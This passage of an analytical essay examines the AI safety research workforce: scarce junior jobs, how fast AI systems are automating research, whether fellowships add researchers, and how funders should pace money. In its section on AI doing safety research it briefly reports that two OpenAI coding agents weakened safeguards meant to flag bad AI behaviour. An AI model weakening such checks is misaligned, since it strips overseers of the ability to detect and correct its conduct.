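Rough figures for job growth support the claim that the field is short of places. A technical workforce of about 600, McAleese's figure, would add around 130 positions a year at 21 percent growth. Even a field of 3,000 people growing at Kidd's 25 percent would add only 750, and replacing people who leave might bring openings to about 900. That is less than half the number of fellows expected to finish in 2026. The real gap is smaller than this comparison implies, because some fellows already have safety jobs and others return to a doctorate. Nobody has published a count of fellows looking for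 work or of open junior jobs.

Today's surplus of beginners differs from the glut in the cobweb model, where employers have all the workers they want. AI safety employers still want to hire more experienced people than they can find. Some of the beginners could fill those jobs by about 2030, but only if they first get several years of supervised work. If they give up, the field will have paid to train them and will still be short of research leads.

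More fellowship places would do little for either problem unless the number of jobs afterwards also grew. A funder could do more by paying for research managers and for first jobs lasting two or three years, including funding for the supervisor's time as well as the junior researcher's salary. Bringing in experienced people from other fields would help sooner, if some of them are willing to supervise.

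## Will AI systems remove the need for human safety researchers?

AI systems already do much of the supervised work through which beginners become research leads. They will probably take over most of the coding, experiment running and debugging that junior researchers do before a doctoral student who starts in 2027 graduates. It is much less certain how long the field will need people to choose problems and check results.

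### How much research AI already does

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August agents put in 3.1 workdays for every day a person worked in its research organization.

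OpenAI followed this in November with success rates, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes. In October, agents working without human help completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates also varied by type of work, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

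OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. If they learned which tasks agents handle well and assigned more of those, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and messages, grouped them, and had Claude rate how far AI had automated each group. None ran fully autonomously, but AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work. Claude was grading its own contribution, so the trend is more informative than the exact share.

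METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside check. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. But according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

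Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how large the acceleration is. It seems fairly clear that there is an acceleration, since the figures from both companies suggest one.

### AI doing safety research

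Many safety researchers hope to automate much of their own field. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS describes this as the field's main strategy. The aim is to build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system that speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up research on making AI more capable.

There are early signs that AI systems could do safety research. In April 2026, Claude completed an open-ended AI safety project in which it proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and revised its approach without human instruction at each step, according to Winsome Marketing's summary of an Anthropic report. A single success doesn't show how often Claude would succeed on other projects.

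Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgment by taking difficult moments from real research sessions and measuring whether Claude could pick a better next step than the human researcher had. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People are more likely to choose badly at difficult moments, so Claude might do less well against them at ordinary ones. Still, the result counts against the idea that AI will never have good research judgment.

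There is less evidence on original ideas. METR (2026) found four improvements that credited an AI agent alongside a person in a public record of training speed gains. All four were real, but the analyst judged none deep. Recent human entries looked similar, and models have improved a great deal since the analysis appeared in April.

An AI system doing safety research may also have the faults that the research is meant to find. In October OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad AI behavior. Mistakes in capabilities research are often easy to notice because the resulting model scores worse, but a safety test that misses a danger gives the same result as a test of a model that has none. People therefore have reason to keep checking safety results even after they stop checking ordinary code.

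Checking AI systems' work may not employ many people. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further inspection, but only the 50 or so most urgent go to human reviewers.

### Why automation can raise or lower demand for people

Suppose a safety project takes a researcher ten days, six for coding and running experiments and four for choosing the question and judging the results. If AI takes over the six days, the researcher can complete two and a half projects in the time that one used to take. An employer that wants the same number of projects needs only 40 percent as many people. But each day of the researcher's work is also worth more, because it produces more research. If the lower cost per project leads funders to want four times as many projects, employers will need 60 percent more people than before.

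The four days of judgment also limit how much AI can help. Even if AI did all the work of the other six days, one person could complete at most two and a half times as many projects.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used similar reasoning to interpret Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code was as good as the old, every model Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. For example, if coding was half the job and researchers could partly substitute extra code for other work, a standard economic model implies that output rose by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If every result instead needed code and other work in fixed proportions, output could at most double, and much of the extra code would be of little use. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

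Both effects on demand are visible at OpenAI. Asked a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount rather than lose the best coding agents. Yet OpenAI's measure of work on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September, partly because the company hired people and moved others into safety. A serious security incident in July involving the AI company Hugging Face also contributed, so the increase was not simply a result of automation.

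Organizations outside the big companies will probably automate more slowly because of the cost. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. A MATS fellow's monthly computing allowance of $8,000 would last just over three days at that rate. Matching that usage for a working year would cost a nonprofit about $600,000 per researcher, unless prices fell.

### What employers expect of juniors and seniors

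The hiring managers and research leads MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer junior staff for technical execution within two to five years. They expected to put more value on strategic judgment, the ability to direct AI systems, and "research taste" (the ability to tell which projects are worth doing).

Senior engineers already get more out of AI tools than juniors do, because they can see when AI has designed a program badly and correct it. Juniors often accept what the AI gives them, and someone else has to rewrite it later.

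Most technical organizations wanted what MATS calls iterators, people who can quickly run experiments on an existing line of research. A majority expected connectors, who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. When a reader asked how well the predictions in MATS's 2024 report had held up, its author replied that MATS had not formally checked.

OpenAI's data partly support these expectations. High-level planning is still a tiny share of what its agents write, and in the six months to July more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. But these figures reflect how people currently use agents, and the agents may be capable of more. Given this limitation and Anthropic's test of research judgment, the forecast that demand for junior execution will fall is more convincing than the forecast that demand for human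 judgment will last.

If junior researchers no longer run experiments, the field also loses a way of training senior researchers, who learn which ideas are promising partly by seeing their own experiments fail. In the earlier example, a beginner needs five of the ten hours a research lead has for supervision each week, and the lead could now spend those five hours directing AI agents instead. Each employer may do better with the agents, even though the field will later need the lead that the beginner would have become.

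AI could also reduce the time it takes to supervise beginners. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. If agents answered enough routine questions to cut the supervision a beginner needs from five hours to a little over three, the lead could take on three beginners instead of two. Beginners with agents can also run more experiments in a year, which may help them develop judgment faster, though there seems to be no good evidence on this yet.

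### When each route delivers

If the chance that a research role still needs a human falls by 15 percent a year, it is 0.85^t after t years. The 15 percent is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rate. In the table, t is measured from the start of training, with three months for a ten-week fellowship and a short job search, one year for an experienced engineer to move into the field, and five years for a doctorate.

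| Assumption | Fellowship (3 months) | Experienced engineer (1 year) | Doctorate (5 years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance falls 15% a year | 96% | 85% | 44% |
| Slower automation: 5% a year | 99% | 95% | 77% |
| Faster automation: 30% a year | 91% | 70% | 17% |
| 15% a year, but the law keeps one role in five human | 97% | 88% | 55% |

If the rate of automation is constant, a role that still needs a human when training ends has the same expected remaining life however long the training took. In the 15 percent case, the doctorate is therefore the better choice only if its graduate does at least about 2.2 times as much good per year as the former fellow (96 divided by 44). The required ratio is 1.3 with slower automation and 5.4 with faster automation.

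This comparison is unfair to the doctorate in some ways. Doctoral students do research while they train, and they can leave early if the field changes. A ten-week fellowship also rarely produces a research lead, so the two routes often prepare people for different jobs. If execution roles disappear at 30 percent a year and lead roles at 5 percent, after five years an execution role has a 17 percent chance of still needing a human and a lead role has a 77 percent chance. A fellow who never gets beyond execution would then be much worse off than a new PhD graduate.

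Experienced engineers look like the safest choice in most of these cases. They arrive within a year and already have the software judgment that makes AI tools productive. They may still lack research taste, so teams still need leads.

Automation could slow if limits on energy or chips stall AI progress, a scenario Anthropic has described but considers unlikely, according to The Decoder. Companies might also slow down on purpose. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. But a partial restriction may achieve little. When OpenAI restricted training work on its Astra models in August, increased use of other models made up for about 85 percent of the lost computing.

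A legal requirement for human oversight would most help people on long training routes, because it matters more the later a person finishes. Its effect on jobs would depend on the wording. If the law required a person to approve each new model, a company could comply with a handful of staff. Requiring independent people to understand and test the evidence would take many more people, all with years of experience.

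### Should the field train quickly or keep the long routes?

AI could take over much of the research before new researchers finish their training. A student who begins a doctorate in autumn 2027 will be about six months into it when OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead most of the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes this extrapolation. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which means AI building better AI.

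Kidd adds that very capable AI may be more dangerous the sooner it arrives, because researchers and governments will have had less time to prepare. A competent researcher in 2027 could then be worth more than an excellent one in 2032.

Todd's extrapolation rests on less than a year of data, and the last few tasks may be much harder to automate than the first quarter of tasks. If people still had to do the most important tenth of the work, the field would need experienced researchers even if AI did the rest. Forecasts of technical labor markets have also been wrong before, including those for petroleum engineers.

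But forecasts can be wrong in either direction, so distrusting them is not enough reason to assume that automation will be slow. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's central estimate.

Uncertainty about how fast the need for humans will fall slightly favors the doctorate. Suppose the chance that a role still needs a human is equally likely to fall by 5 or 30 percent a year. After five years, that chance is the average of 77 and 17 percent, or 47 percent. Using the average rate of 17.5 percent would give only 38 percent. Most of the value of long training comes from the slow case, so a funder who plans only for the average case will undervalue that training.

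Judgment also takes years to develop, so nobody can produce it quickly if automation stalls. In the podcast, from around the start of 2026, Kidd used 2033 as a central estimate for AI that could match people at most tasks, with a 20 percent chance by 2028. On those dates, someone who started a five-year doctorate in 2027 would probably finish in time to be useful. Kidd also defends research that looks as if it would take decades, because AI might later do that work much faster. People first have to develop the ideas far enough for AI systems to take over.

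If the field stops long training and automation turns out to be slow, it will be short of leads for most of a decade. Keeping that training does less harm if automation turns out to be fast, because students halfway through doctorates can leave to do whatever urgent work remains. That is a good reason to keep some doctoral places, but not to put most new money into them while AI is advancing this quickly. Experienced engineers and people in supervised first jobs can produce useful research before 2028, and some of the people in those jobs will become leads if the field still needs them. New doctoral students can also hedge by choosing projects that produce usable safety results in the first year or two.

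## Do training programmes add researchers or only select them?

A fellowship that picks talented people who already want to work in AI safety will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Its value depends on its additionality, meaning the researchers or research that would not exist without it. Donors have put at least $70 million into AI safety training programmes, but few programmes have tried to estimate their additionality.

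### What the programmes publish

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes, including MATS, SPAR and BlueDot Impact. She used AI to find their published results, then checked every figure against the original page.

| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
| --- | --- |
| A comparison group, such as rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
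| The response rate for the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Caveats beside its headline figure | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |

Some of the highest placement rates appear only in advertising. LASR Labs, a research fellowship, reports its 90 percent rate in recruitment posts, and Talos, a governance fellowship, reports its 70 percent rate in a donation appeal. BlueDot reports that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term.

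BlueDot has also published a more careful analysis of an alignment course from 2022. Of the 342 people admitted, 18 were already working on AI safety, and 123 were doing so about two years later. Most of the 105 newcomers were already planning to enter the field when they applied. BlueDot estimated that only the 20 without such plans would not have entered it without the course. At £440 a student, the course cost about £1,400 for each newcomer but £7,500 for each of those 20. Some of the 20 might have entered the field anyway, because public interest in AI surged in 2023.

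### Where alumni go

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 72 of them, or 46 percent, replied. Of those, 78 percent were working on alignment or control, with 49 percent in jobs or internships and 29 percent working independently. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of those who didn't reply were doing such work, to 90 percent, if all of them were. It is likely below 78 percent, because people whose careers have gone well are probably more willing to answer.

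MATS also asked what would have happened without the programme. Seventy-eight percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened, a figure that combines two very different answers. Thirty percent would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would have found their way into the field anyway. That is plausible, but someone willing to work unpaid may still have needed the programme to find a mentor.

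MATS got 123 replies to another survey in 2025 and treats the results as an upper bound. Some figures look wrong. In one recent cohort, 94 percent of the 18 respondents supposedly worked at an AI safety organization and 100 percent at a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced models). The answers about how MATS helped are more useful. Thirty-two people named better skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Better skills improve the research. A résumé line or a reference may only put a fellow ahead of someone just as good, although it also helps employers find capable people faster.

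For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay avoided the problem of low response rates by looking up 647 alumni of nine fellowships on LinkedIn. About 80 percent seemed to be working in AI safety, but Clay judged this quickly and without a formal definition, and people who leave the field have less reason to list a fellowship on their profiles. About 11 percent of alumni had gone on to another fellowship, so adding up the programmes' placements can count the same researcher more than once.

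AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into short research projects, is the only one of the 17 programmes to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* gives very different answers depending on the method:

- Of 101 people at three camps, 21 published on AI or AI safety afterwards but had not before (20.8 percent).
- Eight of those 21 had little earlier research experience in related fields and plausibly changed direction because of the camp (7.9 percent).
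- Four of 24 survey respondents called the camp pivotal (16.7 percent). If none of the people who didn't reply felt the same, that is 4 out of 249 (1.6 percent).

Arb settled on 5 to 10 percent, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each added researcher. Arb's directors had attended the camp, a conflict of interest that Arb disclosed. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of the eight would have changed direction anyway.

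### Would someone else have done the job?

A placement adds a researcher to the field only if the fellow would not otherwise have entered it and nobody equally good would have taken the job.

Suppose a programme trains 100 fellows at $50,000 each and 80 of them get jobs in AI safety. It has spent $5 million, or $62,500 per placement. If 50 of the 80 would have entered the field anyway, the programme brought in 30. If equally good people would otherwise have filled half of those 30 jobs, it added only 15 researchers, at about $333,000 each.

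In general, the number of added researchers is:

P × (1 − a) × (1 − f)

P is the number of placements, a is the share of placed fellows who would have entered anyway, and f is the share of the remaining jobs that someone equally good would have filled. The cost per placement is $62,500 in every row below.

| Would have entered anyway | Other jobs that someone equally good would have filled | Researchers added | Cost of each |
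| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 of 80 | Half | 15 | $333,000 |
| 20 of 80 | Half | 30 | $167,000 |
| 70 of 80 | Half | 5 | $1 million |
| 50 of 80 | None | 30 | $167,000 |
| 50 of 80 | Nine in ten | 3 | $1.67 million |

Even $333,000 per added researcher could be good value, since it is not much more than a senior researcher earns in a year at some AI companies. But a funder who sees only the placement rate can't tell that programme from one that spends five times as much per added researcher.

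Programmes rarely ask whether someone else would have filled the job. 80,000 Hours came close when it reported 15 placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, studied a French programme that helped unemployed young people find work. They decided what share of job seekers in each area would get help, then chose those people at random. After eight months, the people chosen were more likely to have a stable job. But the programme did very little good overall, because the gain faded and came partly from jobs that unassisted job seekers would otherwise have got, especially in weak labour markets and where educated workers competed mainly with one another.

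Applicants for junior jobs in AI safety far outnumber places, but employers struggle to fill jobs for research leads. So a programme that helps one more beginner get a first job may add almost nobody to the field, while one that turns an experienced engineer into a research lead probably adds one researcher. Programmes could test this by asking each employer, at the time of hiring, what it would have done if the fellow had not applied.

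### Comparing applicants near the cutoff

Comparing fellows with rejected applicants can show how many fellows would have entered the field anyway, and a rough comparison takes few resources. Impact Academy, which ran a six-month career programme in 2022–23, surveyed its 30 best rejected applicants, and 14 replied. Its *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* reports that 92 percent of fellows had changed their careers in ways they thought would do more good, as had 71 percent of the rejected applicants who replied. Three more yes answers among those 14 would have closed the gap. The fellows were also stronger candidates to begin with.

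Regression discontinuity deals with that last problem by comparing applicants just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. Kirkebøen and colleagues used this method to compare fields of study in Norway.

For example, suppose 70 percent of applicants just above the cutoff work in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 58 percent of those just below. If crossing the cutoff raises participation in the programme by 80 percentage points, the programme's effect on borderline applicants who take part because they crossed it is 15 percentage points (the 12-point difference divided by 0.8).

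The method requires each applicant's score, the cutoff, a record of who took part, and what work each applicant was doing at a fixed later date. Programmes that score their applicants already have most of this information, and LinkedIn and publication records can supply much of the rest.

Admission also has to follow the scores fairly closely. According to *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, a study of US postdoctoral fellowships, the method is limited when institutes skip competitive proposals to fund others that better suit their priorities. MATS has a similar difficulty because admission depends on mentors' choices, not scores. The best comparison there would be between the lowest-ranked applicants who got offers in summer 2026 and the 63 whom mentors ranked but who got none.

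Most cohorts are too small to study alone. Even a simple comparison would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap between 70 and 58 percent. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 fellows at a time. If each cohort supplied ten people from each side of its cutoff, the study would need 25 cohorts. Programmes would have to pool their data, and the pooled average couldn't show which programme works best.

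Pooling applicant data raises privacy problems, because applicants supplied their details to get a place, not to take part in a study of their careers. Thomas-Walters proposes asking past applicants for consent or documenting a legitimate interest in using the data, and replacing names with codes before the analysis. Future applicants could consent by ticking a box. Research funders have already solved a harder version of this problem. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* describes how six of them shared data on more than 100,000 grant applications through a secure platform.

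### What happened to researchers who just missed a grant

Early-career research grants, like fellowships, are competitive awards to people near the start of their careers. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied Dutch grants of €250,000 for recent PhDs. Of those who narrowly won, 26 percent later got a mid-career grant, compared with 10 percent of those who narrowly lost. Winners were also more likely to become full professors (28 percent compared with 19 percent), but winning did not increase their publications or citations.

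Part of the gap arose because only 40 percent of unsuccessful applicants applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59 percent of winners. Since funders can award only a limited number of mid-career grants, many of those the winners received would probably otherwise have gone to other applicants.

Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on the six funders' pooled applications and found a much smaller effect. Across all applicants, 26 percent of early winners later got another grant, compared with 15 percent of the others. Near the cutoff, the figures were 20 and 18 percent. Most of the overall gap therefore came from differences between the applicants rather than from the grants. Many of these funders had no strict cutoff, so the estimate is less reliable than the Dutch one, but it shows how much a comparison with all rejected applicants could exaggerate a fellowship's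 effect.

Studies also need to follow rejected applicants who leave the field. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) found that narrowly missing a grant from the US National Institutes of Health gave junior researchers an extra 12.6 percent chance of disappearing from its system over the next ten years. Those who remained wrote more highly cited papers than the narrow winners. Wang and colleagues concluded that failure had probably made some of them better researchers. Traag and colleagues suggest instead that rejected researchers were more likely to apply again if their work was already going well.

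*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) compared winners of UK medical research grants with rejected finalists. Winners later raised more research money but had no overall advantage in publications or citations, although women who won got more citations than women who lost. The researchers weighted the data to make the groups similar, but weighting can't correct for differences that the funder didn't record.

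These grants seem to have affected careers more than measurable research output. An AI safety fellowship could have a larger effect, because newcomers may have no other way to get supervision, or a smaller one, because it lasts months instead of years.

### MATS's reply

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field as fast as possible, whether or not they would have got there eventually. Earlier entry has value even for people who would have joined anyway. In the example of 100 fellows, suppose the programme helps the 50 who would have entered anyway to start six months sooner. That adds 25 researcher-years, or 12.5 if equally good people would have done half of that work in the meantime. The 15 added researchers contribute 75 researcher-years if they each work for five years, but only 30 if AI takes over their jobs after two. Speed therefore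 matters relatively more to someone who expects rapid automation. The speed-up still needs to be measured, which programmes could do by comparing how long fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place took to find their first safety job.

Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never shared the results publicly. Those investigations may have improved its grants, but applicants and other donors can't learn from them, and a funder has a stake in how its own grants turn out. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be better, but doubted that one with enough AI safety expertise would be easy to hire while the field is so short of grantmakers.

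One reader suggested choosing a cohort at random from the best applicants. Kidd answered that mentors are volunteers who want the strongest fellows, that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that weaker fellows would waste mentors' time when there may be only a few years left. These are good reasons not to randomize a whole cohort, but they don't apply to looking up past applicants, which changes nobody's admission and requires no waiting.

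A more serious difficulty is that a few people may account for most of a programme's value. Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo Research, a safety organization, would not exist without the programme. Comparing borderline applicants would miss such effects. The comparison is more useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for ten more places than to one deciding whether the programme should exist.

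Thomas-Walters points out that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. They may also be hard to recognize. When a senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior researchers, the two who had done best had been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

### What a programme should publish

A few measures would tell funders and applicants much more than a placement rate:

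- what every fellow is doing 18 months and three years after the programme, listing anyone it can't trace as unknown
- the same information for the rejected applicants closest to the cutoff, including how long both groups took to find a first safety job
- the full cost per fellow, including staff, housing and computing
- what employers would have done if the fellow had not applied
- how many alumni are still in the field a year after a large fall in funding, and how many are in related work from which they could return

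Programmes should fix their definitions publicly before anyone sees the data. Otherwise they could choose whichever measure makes them look best.

Training programmes can prepare now for a fall in funding by recording who pays each of their alumni. In its 2024 survey, MATS counted independent researchers among the 78 percent working on alignment or control, and one respondent had already found short-term grants too stressful to continue with. Someone on a six-month grant counts the same in a placement rate as someone with a permanent job, but is more likely to have to leave when the money runs out.

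## How should funders pace their money?

The number of experienced researchers can't grow as fast as a research budget, which a donor can double in a day. Until more people have trained, part of any new money raises the pay of those already in the field.

### Higher pay or more people

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) studied this effect in American public research. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists responds little to pay, so a significant share of each increase went into higher wages. During the military build-up of 1980 to 1984, for example, federal research spending rose 11 percent as a share of the economy. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 percent, according to Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply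 or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the benefits of public research spending may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Government spending also raised scientists' pay at companies with no public funding, which displaced some private research.

The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of supply. Payroll is the number of people multiplied by their average pay. If payroll grows by a factor of g and the elasticity of supply is e, pay grows by a factor of g^(1/(1+e)) and the number of people by a factor of g^(e/(1+e)). The table shows the effect of a 50 percent increase in payroll.

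| Elasticity of supply | Rise in pay | Rise in number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 14% |
| 2 | 14% | 31% |

The elasticity of labor supply in AI safety probably differs by job. More money for junior posts would mostly add people, while a sudden rise in demand for research leads would mostly raise their pay or move them between safety organizations. The field might still find leads more easily than one would expect from Goolsbee's figures, because it is small and can recruit from the rest of machine learning.

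Higher pay can still help by keeping a research lead from leaving for a job building AI products, and over several years it can attract more people into training. Goolsbee's results are also compatible with high returns on public research, because research can be worth far more than it costs even if a rushed increase buys less of it than a gradual one. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) estimates returns of 140 to 210 percent on nondefense public research in the United States since the Second World War.

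### Paying for training instead

Romer argued that if the number of scientists barely responds to pay, governments should spend less on raising demand for them and more on training them. The United States had done the opposite for two decades by giving companies tax credits and grants for research.

Romer thought universities were the bottleneck. A university with a fixed number of professors in each subject may prefer to discourage science students rather than shrink its other departments. At 21 selective universities, 54 percent of students in a sample of mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85 percent in English. Students also had little information about jobs. Romer's research assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering what their graduates earned, and none supplied the distribution of salaries.

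Romer proposed paying universities about $1 billion a year to produce 100,000 more science and engineering graduates, or $10,000 for each one. He also proposed fellowships that would offer students $20,000 a year for three years of graduate training. Students could use them at any suitable programme, so universities would have a reason to offer training that led to jobs. Romer suggested choosing the recipients at random from a pool of promising school-leavers so that the government could measure whether the fellowships worked.

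Romer's plan had to address an existing surplus of PhDs. Between the early 1980s and 1995, the number of recent science and engineering PhDs working at universities rose from about 17,000 to 23,000, but the number with faculty jobs stayed at about 8,500. Romer argued that these PhDs had trained only for university careers, while companies needed researchers with different training.

In AI safety, Romer's plan would backfire if funders used it to pay for more beginners. The field already trains far more fellows than it has junior openings, and no large outside industry would hire them as safety researchers. Teitelbaum (2007), a demographer at the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, similarly warned Congress against increasing the supply of scientists without a comparable increase in demand.

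The argument works better for research leads, who really are scarce. Paying for two- or three-year supervised jobs would increase their supply. Romer's idea of portable funding could also help, because a junior researcher whose employer closed could take the remaining money to a new employer.

### What happened when the NIH budget doubled

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. That was a 66 percent increase after adjusting for the rising cost of research, according to *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009). Growth then slowed to 3 percent in 2004 and to zero by 2007. Because costs kept rising, the budget bought 10.9 percent less research in 2007 than in 2004.

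During the boom, the extra money attracted so many more applicants that grants were about as hard to win as before. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) compares 2003 with the average for 1995 to 1998. The number of grants rose 47 percent and applications rose 43 percent, so the success rate stayed at about 30 percent. Admissions to biomedical PhD programmes rose 23 percent in five years. Laboratories also hired more graduate assistants (Blume-Kohout and Clack). Freeman and Van Reenen report that the number of postdocs in biology grew 18 percent, while senior life-science faculty grew 13 percent.

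The success rate fell once the growth stopped. These are Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for the NIH's main research grant, the R01, and its equivalents:

| Applicants | Year | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-time | 2003 | 8,377 | 1,720 | 20.5% |
| First-time | 2006 | 9,399 | 1,384 | 14.7% |
| Previously funded | 2003 | 16,325 | 5,730 | 35.1% |
| Previously funded | 2006 | 19,822 | 4,677 | 23.6% |

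For both groups together, the success rate fell from 30 to 21 percent. If applications had stayed at their 2003 level, fewer awards would have lowered the rate only to about 25 percent. The rest of the fall came from an 18 percent rise in applications. Scientists who feared losing their laboratories sent in more proposals, which made each one less likely to succeed and took time they could have spent on research.

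Young researchers bore much of the burden. In the 1970s, about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen thought that no more than 20 to 30 percent of the larger group in the 2000s could expect a position in academic research. Hur and colleagues found that after the budget rose, American postdocs stayed in these temporary jobs longer but did not publish more. They also found that foreign postdocs with permanent residence published more without staying longer.

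Universities had also expanded their laboratory space by 50 percent in a decade, according to MPR News' *US science suffering from booms and busts in funding* (2014). The University of Virginia increased its biomedical laboratory space from 233,000 to 416,000 square feet between 2007 and 2013 and planned to add 700 scientists and support staff. But its NIH funding fell by almost a third over roughly the same period, and it cut more than 300 jobs instead.

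Virginia may not be typical. Issues in Science and Technology's *Have Universities Overbuilt Biomedical Research Facilities?* compares universities' total laboratory space with NIH funding, adjusted for inflation. Universities had just under 7,000 square feet per million dollars from 1987 to 1995, 4,300 in 2003 and 5,700 in 2011. So in 2011 they still had less space relative to funding than before the doubling. But nobody has shown that 7,000 was the right amount, and we can't tell from a national average how many universities were left with empty laboratories.

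It is unclear how much extra science the doubling produced. Freeman and Van Reenen note that the number of American biomedical papers kept growing at about the same rate as before, though they could not tell what would have happened without the money or whether the papers got better. Sampat (2023), in *Doubling Down*, calls the effects "mixed, at best" and recommends gradual, sustained increases.

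### A bust without a budget cut

The NIH budget never fell sharply in dollar terms. Its growth stopped, and that was enough to cause a crisis.

Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a model economists normally use for investment in machinery. A field needs many more entrants while it is growing than it does once it reaches its new size. A hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers in which 10 percent leave each year needs 100 entrants a year to stay the same size. If a donor wants the field to grow to 1,500 and it does so in one year, it needs 600 entrants that year and only 150 the next. Three-quarters of the openings for newcomers disappear, even though the field is as large as the donor wanted. If the field instead adds 100 researchers a year for five years, it needs between 200 and 240 entrants a year and then 150. Openings still fall noticeably, but far fewer people will have trained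 for jobs that no longer exist.

Rapid growth also costs more per person added, because laboratories have to hire, train and reorganize all at once. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that these costs rise faster than the rate of growth. For example, if they rise with the square of the number of people added, adding 500 in one year costs five times as much as adding 100 a year for five years.

Teitelbaum blamed the use of research grants to pay for PhD students and postdocs, because the extra trainees later applied for grants of their own. He compared this to a faulty thermostat that turns up the heat as the room gets warmer. He cites a 2002 article in *Science* that estimated the NIH budget would have to keep growing by at least 6 to 8 percent a year to avoid serious trouble.

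AI safety has a similar weakness. Its donors pay for fellowships, and the fellows then need donors to pay for their jobs. If grants stop growing for two years, the field could have a severe shortage of positions even if no donor withdraws.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

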